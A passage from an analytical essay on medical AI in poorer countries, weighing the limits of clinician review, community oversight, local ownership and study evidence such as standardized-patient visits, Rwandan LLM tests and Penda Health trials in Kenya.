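In the *Lancet* article *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human review of medical AI reassures people more than it protects them. They give three reasons why such review fails.

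AI learns from records of past care, so it can spread any unfairness in them to every clinic that uses the software. If hospitals have long admitted fewer children from remote villages, software trained on their records may rate these children as less in need of a bed. A nurse who has rarely seen a child from these villages admitted would see nothing odd in the rating.

The people worst affected may also belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, and a single, supposedly neutral reviewer is unlikely to notice them. Suppose researchers test TB software on 400 people with the disease, 100 in each of four groups. The table gives invented figures for the share of cases the software finds in each group.

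| | Without HIV | With HIV | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92% | 90% | 91% |
| Women | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Both | 91% | 75% | 83% |

A programme that compared women with men, or people with HIV with everyone else, would see 75% and might accept it. It would have to look at women with HIV separately to learn that the software misses 40 in every 100. A nurse who sees two such women a year would have too few cases to notice.

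The third reason is that clinicians have too little time and freedom to question the software. They also tend to defer to it, and Abulibdeh and colleagues think this is as much a habit of mind as a result of pressure, so a lighter workload might not stop it. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe a doctor who reads a thyroid scan as showing a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have needless and harmful treatment. If she overrules it, she has to justify her decision in writing and may be liable if the software was right, so she might accept it despite her own reading.

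Many people who work on medical AI in poorer countries still want a human reviewer. Participants in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, an interview study, called human judgement indispensable, partly because models are often trained on data from rich countries and a local expert can tell when a prediction doesn't fit. Another response is to improve the review. Duke Health's *Comment* lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to step in. Penda's clinical officers have the authority and much of the knowledge, but not much time in an 11-minute consultation. A community health worker with an X-ray score on her phone lacks the knowledge, however long she has, so the charge that review is only symbolic is much stronger in her case.

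### Deliberation, suspension and liability

Abulibdeh and colleagues would first make AI's suggestions one part of a discussion about the patient. With the feverish two-year-old, for instance, the nurse might give her own view, the mother might say what she has noticed and what she can manage, and they would then weigh the software's suggestion against both. A nurse may find it easier to disagree in a conversation than to reject a finished plan on a screen. But conversation takes time, which the researchers themselves say clinicians don't have, and a health worker alone in a village has no colleague to talk to.

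Advocates of local control also want communities to govern the AI systems used in their care, with the power to suspend any that do harm. This goes further than letting a health ministry withdraw a tool, because the people at risk would make that decision themselves. A district committee that included patients could, for example, demand results broken down by sex, illness and distance from the clinic.

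Such a committee could also wrongly switch off software that was saving lives. It would hear about children who died after the software advised their parents to wait, but not about children who lived because the software referred them to hospital. In the hypothetical district, the software missed 20 of the 100 children who needed a hospital, but without it all 100 stayed at home. Switching it off after a few deaths would raise the number left at home from 20 to 100, unless the committee had something to replace it with.

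Their last proposal is to make the organisations that design and deploy a system liable for the harm it causes, instead of the clinician who used it. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people share responsibility for an injustice when their actions help to produce it. ICTworks describes a rural nurse who sees more than 70 patients a day. If she approves a wrong recommendation, the managers who gave her that workload and the company that relied on her to catch its errors have both contributed to any harm that follows. Unlike the other two proposals, this one places no further demands on health workers or patients, and it gives the organisations a reason to look for faults themselves.

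### What clinics lack besides advice

Even an AI system with perfect oversight may do little good in a clinic that has no medicines. In *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI*, McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues (2025) argue that enthusiasts for AI misjudge what poor health systems lack. They use a list from Paul Farmer, a physician and anthropologist who worked in Haiti and Rwanda. He held that good care needs staff, stuff (medicines and equipment), space, systems and support (including food, transport and money for patients). They give the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without error, but saves nobody because the hospital has no antibiotics or intravenous fluids.

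In the invented district, the software recognises 80 of the 100 children who need a hospital. If only one in five of those 80 reaches one, 16 children are treated. Perfect software would raise that to 20, while transport that got three in five to the hospital would raise it to 48 with the same software.

McCoy and colleagues therefore want every dollar spent on AI weighed against other uses, since the money for a month of cloud computing could instead buy essential medicines. They ask funders to match technology spending with proportional investment in the rest of the health system. ICTworks similarly suggests checking whether a project has budgeted at least as much for training and managing the change as for software licences.

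They also distrust some of the institutions promoting AI. The World Bank has described remote villages gaining world-class care through AI. But it and the International Monetary Fund once made loans conditional on policies that led health ministries to charge patients more, and the fees kept many poor people from getting care. In *The Last Thing US Healthcare Needs Is an AI Takeover* (2026), Karim Sariahmed and Marc Shi, two doctors who treat poor patients in the United States, complain that medical journals constantly cover whether AI works but hardly ever who profits from it.

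McCoy and colleagues are less clear about how much has to be in place first. They write at one point that AI should enter strategic discussions only when a health system is strong in all five areas, but elsewhere they say that there is no universal threshold and that they don't want to halt AI. The strict requirement would have ruled out ePOCT+, despite its success in Tanzania. The looser position fits that trial well, because the facilities got tests and training along with the tablets.

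Dahir and Muse (2026), in *Foundation first*, turn the looser version into a procedure. They work at Amoud University in Somaliland and write about Somalia, where about half the population had electricity in 2023. Their example is a phone app that detects malnutrition from photographs of children in nomadic families. Before a programme expands the app, they would want a reliable supply of therapeutic food, trained health workers, solar charging, an app that works offline, and a ministry that can pay for the licences after the pilot ends. They argue that money should go first to whichever of these is missing, because otherwise the app will identify malnourished children who can't get treatment.

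One of their tests is whether a tool improves an existing path to care "rather than substitute for missing care". This puts them at odds with supporters of unsupervised AI, who want AI to substitute for missing care.

### Who owns the tools

Mary-Anne Hartley, a doctor who directs a global health AI laboratory in Switzerland, thinks local control matters more than any particular product. "We have to have ownership of these tools," she told TechCabal, adding that Africa can't rely on other countries to make them. Even when a foreign donor pays for a pilot, she wants African institutions to control the data, the models and the rules for their use. She also thinks scarcity can help, because teams with little money and computing power have to choose their data carefully and learn to keep correcting imported systems that misread a local language or disease pattern.

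A clinic that rents a foreign company's model can't see what the model learned from, and the company can change or withdraw it. Models that developers call "open" solve only part of the problem. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of them come without the training data or the methods used to prepare it, so outsiders can't audit how they came to behave as they do.

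Hartley's laboratory has released a family of medical models with all of this made public. EPFL, the Swiss university that houses the laboratory, reports that each model did better than the general model it was built on, with a largest gain of 6.6 percentage points on medical exams. The laboratory is preparing trials at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania to see when doctors follow the models' advice and what happens to their patients. The models still come from a Swiss laboratory with Swiss funding. A Tanzanian university can inspect and retrain them because everything is published, but it would need the staff and computers to do so.

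Local control may also reduce accuracy. *AfriMed-QA* (2024) tested 30 LLMs on questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. Models specialised for medicine did worse than general ones, and models small enough for a clinic to run on its own devices were among the weakest and had difficulty passing. Newer small models may do better.

Africans have built their own tools, including AfriMed-QA. *The test African health AI keeps failing* (2026), an opinion article in Kenya's The Star, also points to malaria microscopy software from Makerere University and a cervical cancer screening tool from Mbarara, both in Uganda. It calls for "African principals, not African participants" and says Kenya's planned AI law should reflect that principle.

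National ownership doesn't guarantee that patients have a say. A company in Nairobi or Lagos may know little about a herding family in the north of its own country. In southern Africa, rural patients are often missing from health records, allAfrica reports, so a model trained entirely on national data can still serve them badly.

### Machines for the poor, doctors for the rich

If poor people get software while rich people get doctors, critics may call the software second-class medicine. They may mean that it is less accurate, or they may have an objection that doesn't depend on how well it performs, such as that the patient never deals with a human being or has nobody to complain to.

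Lower accuracy is the most familiar complaint. *Quality of care*, an article on measuring health services, discusses whether doctors in remote African villages should treat fever by the same guidelines as North American medical centres, and notes that some people accept less effective care when the alternative is none. Prince and colleagues reply that people everywhere are owed the same standard of health, although poorer governments may take longer to reach it.

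If the AI were more accurate than a doctor on average, this complaint would hold only for groups with worse results than the average, such as the women with HIV in the table above. The opposite complaint might even arise. *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap* (2025) describes a version of it in American medicine, where insurers use AI to deny claims and poorly funded clinics struggle to afford comparable systems.

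Patients would still lack human contact however accurate the machine became. *The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming law article described by Bar-Ilan University, argues that patients are often anxious, confused or dependent on others, so care involves a relationship as well as information. Human contact matters more for some decisions than for others. People in rich countries seldom meet the radiologist who reads their X-ray, and some Americans with diabetes already get their eye results from autonomous software, yet few people would call this second-class care. But a woman who learns from a text message that she has incurable cancer has a real grievance if a richer woman would hear it from a doctor.

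The person she needs doesn't have to make the decision, though. A community health worker could sit with her and explain the software's result. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* warns that something valuable may be lost when AI replaces an established workforce that functions well. But a phone service that answers a mother at nine in the evening, when the dispensary is shut, replaces nobody. The objection is therefore much stronger when AI replaces a nurse than when it reaches someone who had no nurse.

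The objection that patients have no right to complain holds up best. A patient who doubts her doctor can ask for reasons, go to someone else or report him. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* connects human oversight with accountability and informed consent for this reason. It also considers the reply that a patient can always say no to a machine, though refusing means little if no other care is available.

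Suppose doctors get 5% of decisions wrong and the AI only 2%. Over 100,000 decisions, the AI makes 3,000 fewer mistakes, which is a very large benefit, but it still makes 2,000. The patients affected need someone to review their cases, treat them and pay for the harm. A health service could provide a staffed complaints line, an appeal to a clinician and an organisation that accepts liability, without requiring a clinician to approve all 100,000 decisions. Many patients have none of these now, especially if they rely on informal providers, but that doesn't justify a government leaving them out of a new system when it could include them from the start.

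### Decades to build, and chatbots already in use

The obvious objection is that patients can't wait. The Tony Blair Institute points out that training more staff won't close the gap for decades and that patients already use chatbots. allAfrica's *Ai in Healthcare*, a report on a webinar about African hospitals, mentions that some patients arrive with information from a chatbot and may expect too much of it. On this view, a government that builds its health system first will leave people with unregulated chatbots in the meantime.

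Few of the critics propose waiting decades. Dahir and Muse write that Somalia doesn't have to choose between a stronger health system and AI, and they accept that some of the foundations can develop alongside the software. Reliable electricity and better records would improve care even if the AI failed. Some forms of local control are also quick to set up and don't require new hospitals. A ministry can include the right to suspend a tool in its first contract. In *AfroPHC-MOOVE* (2025), organisers invited African primary care clinicians to test whether ChatGPT and other chatbots give safe advice for the settings where the clinicians work.

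The popularity of chatbots shows that people want advice, but not that the advice is good or that a ministry should spend money on more of it. Because people already use chatbots, governments have a reason to test them and warn the public about the dangerous ones. Prince and colleagues add that being unable to provide good care today doesn't release a government from planning to provide it later, so a ministry that uses software as a stopgap still owes its people a plan for good care.

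The critics have less to offer a village that has no health worker this year. Whether the village should wait for the rest of the health system to improve before using AI depends on what else is missing. If sputum tests and TB drugs are within reach and the village lacks only someone to read X-rays, withholding good software is hard to defend. If the drugs are missing too, the software can identify people who are probably ill but can't get them treated.

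## Whether AI alone does better than the care patients now get

Whether an AI system should make a decision alone depends partly on how well health workers make it now. This is hard to measure from clinic records, which are little help because clinicians don't record the diseases they miss. Researchers instead send actors posing as patients to clinics, and some have also had actors consult chatbots.

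### What actors find in clinics

The actors are healthy local people. Researchers train them for several weeks, each to portray one illness. An actor visits clinics unannounced, answers questions the same way at each one, and afterwards records what the clinician asked, ordered and prescribed. The researchers know which illness each actor is portraying, so they can count right and wrong decisions.

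*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 1,861 such visits from India, China, Kenya and South Africa between 2015 and 2018. The actors described much the same complaint as the man in the Nairobi clinic, a cough and fever lasting two to three weeks. A clinician should then order a chest X-ray or a sputum test for TB. The share who did so ranged from 4% among practitioners without a medical degree in Patna, India, to 90% at county hospitals in China. In Nairobi, clinicians ordered a sputum smear at half the visits, but there were only 42.

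Clinicians also gave or prescribed medicine at 83% of the visits, and much of it was unnecessary or harmful. Steroids and some antibiotics can mask the symptoms of TB and delay its diagnosis. In Patna, 89% of visits to qualified private doctors ended with an antibiotic, a steroid or a medicine the researchers couldn't identify, compared with 8% of visits to public clinics in South Africa. Software that greatly improved on the care in Patna might therefore still do worse than a South African public clinic.

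The results for other diseases are also poor. *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* reports that earlier actor studies in China, India and Kenya found correct diagnoses at 12% to 52% of visits. Even a correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to the right treatment. *Using standardized patients to assess the quality of type 2 diabetes care* found that village clinics in rural western China recognised type 2 diabetes at 69.6% of visits, and larger health centres and hospitals almost always did, but the rate of correct treatment across the whole system was below 30%.

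### Why clinicians do less than they know

Clinicians' lack of knowledge explains only part of this. In Delhi and in China, researchers returned to the same clinicians some weeks after the actors' visits and described an imaginary patient with identical symptoms. For the imaginary patient, the share who recommended a suitable TB test was 62 percentage points higher in Delhi and 47 points higher in China than it had been for the actor. The clinicians also said they would give fewer unnecessary medicines. Researchers call this difference between what clinicians know to do and what they actually do the know-do gap.

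Si and colleagues attribute wasteful care mainly to financial incentives, the way clinics are organised, habits of thought and relations with patients. For example, a clinician who profits from selling medicines has a reason to sell one, and may worry that a patient who leaves with nothing will go elsewhere next time.

Software might narrow the gap between what clinicians know and what they do. Fatigue doesn't affect it late in the day, and it doesn't profit from selling antibiotics, although the company that runs it might. Supporters of unsupervised AI can also use the gap to argue against decision support, because a clinician who knows she should order a sputum test but doesn't may also ignore a software recommendation to order one.

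But if clinicians do so much better with a described patient than with one in the room, a written test may also overstate how well an LLM would do in practice.

### The Rwandan question study

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a written test that used questions from Rwandan health workers. Over three weeks, 101 community health workers in four districts recorded questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients. They described each patient, said what they thought was wrong and what they had done, and asked for advice. They submitted 7,143 questions, and local nurses accepted 5,609. About a fifth of the accepted questions were about malaria and a seventh about mothers and newborns.

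Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered the questions as if they were staffing an advice line. Five LLMs also answered them: Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, an open medical model. Six senior Rwandan doctors then assessed the answers to a random sample of 524 questions. They scored each answer from one to five on 11 measures, including agreement with medical consensus, missing information, the likelihood and severity of harm, and understanding of local conditions. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the assessors couldn't agree.

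In English, Gemini-2-Flash averaged 4.56 points, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B 3.99. All five outscored the local clinicians. Gemini beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average, and by 0.38 to 1.10 on individual measures. It was also more consistent, averaging at least 4.32 on every topic. The clinicians did worst on family planning, where the general practitioners averaged 3.42 and the nurses 3.24.

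When the researchers asked the questions in Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored 0.15 points lower on average but still beat the clinicians, while Meditron-70B produced nothing usable.

An LLM's answer cost about a third of a US cent in English and just under half a cent in Kinyarwanda. The researchers paid $5.43 for a general practitioner's answer and $3.80 for a nurse's, which is probably more than a health service would pay.

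Checking the LLMs' answers would cost far more than producing them. The senior doctors received $9.17 for each assessment. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that price. They consider human checking unsustainable on that scale and want researchers to develop automated checks.

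### What the written answers leave out

The models received tidier questions than a working service would. The nurses had rejected more than a fifth of the questions for not following the required format, lacking information an adviser would need, or being inaudible. Linguists had also corrected the transcripts. A health worker alone in a village would send her question unchecked, and an unsupervised LLM would have to notice when vital information was missing.

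The scoring seems to have favoured long answers. In one example, a health worker asked about a 52-year-old woman, weighing 38 kilograms, who had been shouting during a commemoration of the 1994 genocide. The clinician replied in a few lines that she might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini's reply was several times longer and suggested breathing exercises, checking whether she had enough to eat, and places to refer her. Across the study, clinicians did well at leaving out irrelevant material but poorly at including everything important. The assessors had time to read long replies, but a health worker attending to a distressed patient may not.

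A good average score can also hide a few dangerous answers. If 98 of 100 answers scored 4.6 and two, perhaps about the sickest patients, scored 1, the average would still be about 4.53, the same as GPT-4o's.

Each model also gave only one reply, so it couldn't ask a question and use the answer. The replies didn't affect any patient's care, and Rutunda and colleagues warn that health workers might not follow them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compares GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma with Kenyan clinicians, but it also uses written cases.

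The Rwandan study also compared the models with doctors and senior nurses, whereas many of these patients now depend on the community health worker's own judgement. She probably knows less medicine than a doctor, so an LLM's advantage in knowledge may be larger than the study suggests. But the LLM has only her description of a patient she has seen in person.

### Chatbots that interview actors

A chatbot that consults with an actor has to gather information itself. Si and colleagues had actors consult ERNIE Bot 3.5, a free chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, 384 times between December 2023 and April 2024. The actors played patients with asthma in half the consultations and patients with unstable angina, a type of chest pain that can precede a heart attack, in the other half. In 2025, the researchers arranged 40 consultations each with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and primary care doctors in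 Luohe, a Chinese city of 2.4 million people. The table shows the share of consultations with each result.

| | Correct diagnosis | Correct medicine | Unnecessary test | Unnecessary or harmful medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Luohe | 25.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| ERNIE Bot 3.5 | 77.3% | 94.3% | 91.9% | 57.8% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 92.5% | 100% | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |

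The chatbots recognised far more of the illnesses than the doctors did, but the scoring favoured the chatbots, because a consultation counted as correct if any suggested diagnosis was right, and chatbots tend to suggest several. If only the first diagnosis is counted, ERNIE Bot's score falls to 55.5%, which is still more than twice the doctors' 25%.

The actors also portrayed only sick people, so the diagnosis score is similar to sensitivity, and specificity wasn't measured. A program that told every patient she might have asthma or angina would have scored 100%.

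The chatbots' main weakness was overtreatment. ChatGPT-4o recommended an average of 5.5 medicines per consultation, compared with 0.65 from the doctors. Si and colleagues report that a similar share of what the chatbots and the doctors ordered was unnecessary, but the chatbots ordered much more. A poor family that followed the advice could spend its money on five medicines when one would have been enough. ERNIE Bot also recommended more medicines to actors who said they were well off (4.45 on average) than to those who said they were poor (3.73).

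None of the study's eight measures recorded whether a chatbot sent the patient with angina to hospital, though a referral could matter more to her survival than the medicines it named. The study therefore supports the claim that a chatbot can recognise a common illness from an interview better than some primary care doctors do, but it provides much less support for letting the chatbot choose the treatment.

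An earlier study, *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care*, used the same method in August 2023 to test ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In 27 consultations covering nine diseases, ChatGPT gave a correct diagnosis in 74% and recommended an appropriate medicine in 82%, but it also recommended unnecessary or harmful medicines in 85%. Its performance varied when an actor presented the same disease again.

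### When ordinary people use a chatbot

A mother writing to the chatbot about her feverish daughter may not know which symptoms matter and, unlike an actor, hasn't learned a consistent answer to every question it is likely to ask.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much difference the user makes. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Each participant said what might be wrong and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

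When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but named a relevant condition less often.

Information got lost at two points. First, people didn't tell the model enough. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out some of the relevant information, and in 7 of those 16 the person mentioned more symptoms later. Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but they listed 2.2 possible conditions on average, and only about a third of those were correct.

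The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the right advice, to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

A service that made the decision itself, for example by booking an ambulance, would avoid the second loss, because the user wouldn't have to choose among suggestions. It would still depend on what the user told it. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong action in more than four cases out of ten, so letting them decide how urgently a patient needed care would still have been unsafe.

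Testing on simulated patients would have missed much of this. When Bean and colleagues had other LLMs play the users, the simulated users chose the right action in 57.3% of cases, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong. The trained actors in China may similarly have made the chatbots look better.

The British results may not hold for a parent in rural Tanzania. Without a chatbot, she might find much less help than the control group did, so even a flawed chatbot could improve her decision. But she might also find it harder to describe the illness in a language the model handles well. The participants also weren't frightened, because nobody was really ill.

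### From a good answer to a good decision

A written case usually contains the facts needed to solve it. In a real consultation, someone has to gather those facts, and some will be missing if nobody examines the patient. If nobody counts a coughing two-year-old's breaths, an LLM can ask for the number but can't work it out. Si and colleagues chose illnesses that a good interview alone could identify, so their study provides little evidence about conditions that need an examination or a test.

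A fact can also be missing because nobody asked for it. ERNIE Bot covered 20% of the essential questions and tests on the researchers' checklist, and only 5% in asthma cases. The doctors covered 37%, ChatGPT-4o 53% and DeepSeek R1 65%. ERNIE Bot usually named the right illness anyway, which suggests that it recognised a typical pattern from a few details. This method fails when the patient is unusual, like the pregnant woman taking enalapril.

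Patients also describe their symptoms vaguely or guess at the cause. Some people in the British study asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which led the model to reply narrowly. A clinician asked the same question can look at the patient and start the questioning again.

The same symptoms can also point to different diseases in different places. Suppose a man has a long-lasting cough, night sweats and weight loss, and suppose this combination is ten times as common among people with TB as among other people with long-lasting coughs. The odds that he has TB are then

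odds after hearing his symptoms = odds before × 10

If one in 1,000 people with long-lasting coughs in his area has TB, a tenfold rise in the odds brings his chance of having it to about 1%. If one in ten has it, the same rise brings his chance to 53%. An LLM trained mostly on text from rich countries may assume a local rate closer to one in 1,000 unless it has information about where the man lives and how common TB is there. A written test won't reveal this mistake if its cases don't match the local mix of illness.

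### No trial of an LLM deciding alone

A limited search found no trial in which an LLM managed real patients without supervision in a low-resource setting. One may exist, but the case for letting LLMs decide alone there rests on tests that used written answers, actors and imaginary scenarios. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the LLM advised clinical officers, who made the decisions. Image software came closer to managing patients without supervision in the Rwandan eye-screening trial.

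In the Rwandan study that Menon and colleagues planned, the LLM analyses recorded consultations only after they end, so its output can't affect patients' care. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) calls this a silent trial. Health workers began enrolling in July 2025, and PATH expected results that September.

A silent trial can safely show how often an LLM would have decided differently from the health worker. If the worker refers a child whom the LLM would have kept at home, and the hospital finds severe pneumonia, the researchers can count that as a dangerous mistake by the LLM. They can't observe what the family would have done with the LLM's advice, or whether the LLM would have asked questions the worker didn't. To learn that, they would have to let the LLM interview patients.

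*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) examines a conversational system in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study mainly tests whether such a system is workable there. To show whether patients do better with AI alone, a trial would have to compare existing care with AI used without a clinician's review.

### How far the older results still apply

The Rwandan, Chinese and British studies included GPT-4o, which was already in use in August 2024. OpenAI has since released several newer generations. In April 2026, *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used GPT-5.4, then the strongest model in its tests, in a randomised comparison of how well physicians handled written cases with and without the model. Because it used written cases, the comparison also leaves out much of what happens with a real patient.

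The best models of late 2026 would probably score at least as well on medical knowledge as the older models did. In 2023, GPT-3.5 gave a correct diagnosis in 74% of its consultations with actors playing patients. In 2025, ChatGPT-4o reached 92.5% and DeepSeek R1 reached 100%, although on fewer diseases. The later models also asked more of the essential questions, which should help when a patient leaves something out.

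Overtreatment improved much less. GPT-3.5 prescribed unnecessary or harmful medicines in 85% of consultations, and DeepSeek R1 still did so in 60% and ordered an unnecessary test in every one. Newer models may overtreat less, but these results give no reason to assume so. Developers could tell a model which medicines the clinic stocks and what the patient can afford, though Si and colleagues say that researchers have hardly studied the effect of giving a model a budget.

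Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. In their study, people who used a model identified a relevant condition at most 36% as often as the model did alone. If the same ratio held for a perfect model, its users would still identify a relevant condition only about 36% of the time. The gap might be much smaller for a model that interviewed people well and gave one clear instruction, but only a test with real users could show that.

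Newer models also can't supply missing examination findings or test results. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (July 2026), Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues judged LLMs not yet safe for autonomous clinical decision support. Several of these researchers work for the company Atman Labs.

The figures for human care are getting old too. When Daniels and colleagues sent actors to clinics, rapid molecular tests for TB were only just becoming available in most of the places they studied. Some clinics have since given their staff AI advice, as Penda Health has in Nairobi. A ministry deciding now would learn more by sending actors to its own clinics and having the same actors consult the system it wants to buy. Including some healthy people would show how often the clinics and the system each treat someone who isn't ill.

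## Whether a health worker in the loop catches the machine's mistakes

Decision support relies on a health worker to act on good advice and reject bad advice. Three studies carried out in Kenya and Nigeria in 2025 recorded what workers did with an LLM's comments on patients they were seeing. The LLM only advised in all three, so the results show how well workers review its advice, not how it would perform without supervision.

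### Fewer errors in the notes at Penda Health

Penda Health and OpenAI studied AI Consult, Penda's tool that comments on clinical officers' notes with green, yellow and red alerts. OpenAI makes the underlying model and paid for the research. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. In each clinic, a random half of the clinicians could see the alerts. For the others, the software recorded its alerts without showing them, so the researchers knew what those clinicians would have seen.

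A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the notes of clinicians who had it. That is about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. These figures imply that treatment errors still occurred at about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

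The effect on diagnosis and treatment was smaller before Penda began urging clinicians to respond to the alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but these differences could be due to chance. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an alert still red, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts, partly because slow software delivered some of them late. Penda sped up the software, asked respected colleagues to promote it and told each clinician how they ranked against the others. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before they saw any alert. The share of their visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%.

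The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with a green alert about treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red one. A green alert gives the clinician no prompt to look again, so reviewing alerts can't catch the problems that the software misses.

The gains come from physicians' ratings of visit notes, which are an imperfect measure. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which may make the same care look better. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

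Penda's safety reports include a case in which review may have failed completely. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the study, when alerts didn't always display properly, and nobody could establish whether the clinician saw them. The reports contain no case in which the software's advice created a new danger, but in one case it failed to suggest a safer alternative to a medicine unsuitable for early pregnancy.

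### A trial that followed the patients

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested whether better notes meant that patients recovered more often. It ran in Penda's clinics between April and July 2025 and used a newer release of the same model. It was more independent than the first study because the Gates Foundation paid for it and OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

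The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients, whom they telephoned after 3 and 14 days. Family physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure could mean a return visit with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

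Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the LLM tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer didn't. Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08).

The two results differ because the raw figures pool every patient, while the adjusted figure accounts for each patient's clinic and officer. The trial randomized officers, not patients, and the two groups of officers saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where officers with the tool did most of their work, the pooled figures will make the tool look worse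 than it is.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but this imbalance is the most likely reason for it. An invented example with two clinics shows how it can happen.

| | Treatment failures with the tool | Treatment failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
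| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The tool does better in each clinic and worse overall, because officers with the tool saw most of the sicker patients.

The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer one. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the interval runs from 13 fewer to one more, so it doesn't prove a benefit. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average and so tends to make them agree.

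The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, who might benefit most from having a mistake corrected. Bilal Mateen of PATH, a senior author, calls the result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The university adds that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital stays and deaths.

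The notes improved, as they did in the earlier study. Reviewers more often judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and the trial found no clear difference in how they treated high blood pressure or malnutrition.

### How officers handled the red alerts

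The same trial directly examined the officers' review of the software. Its panel looked at 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 plainly unsafe or inappropriate. The last two groups made up 4.2% of the alerts.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716 (71.6%).

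In most of these 716 unjustified responses, officers neglected good advice rather than obeying blindly. Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, and officers complied fully with only 195. Even if all of those cases were among the 716, that leaves at least 439 in which an officer disregarded some or all of the advice without good reason, though the panel thought it sound. It is harder to say whether officers would reliably reject bad advice, because only 42 of the alerts were bad.

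The 4.2% figure doesn't measure how often the software would be wrong on its own. The software raises a red alert when it finds a problem in a plan an officer has already made, and it relies on the officer's notes to do so. The panel didn't assess how the software would have handled the patient from the start, or count the visits at which it should have raised an alert and failed to.

### A second opinion in Kano

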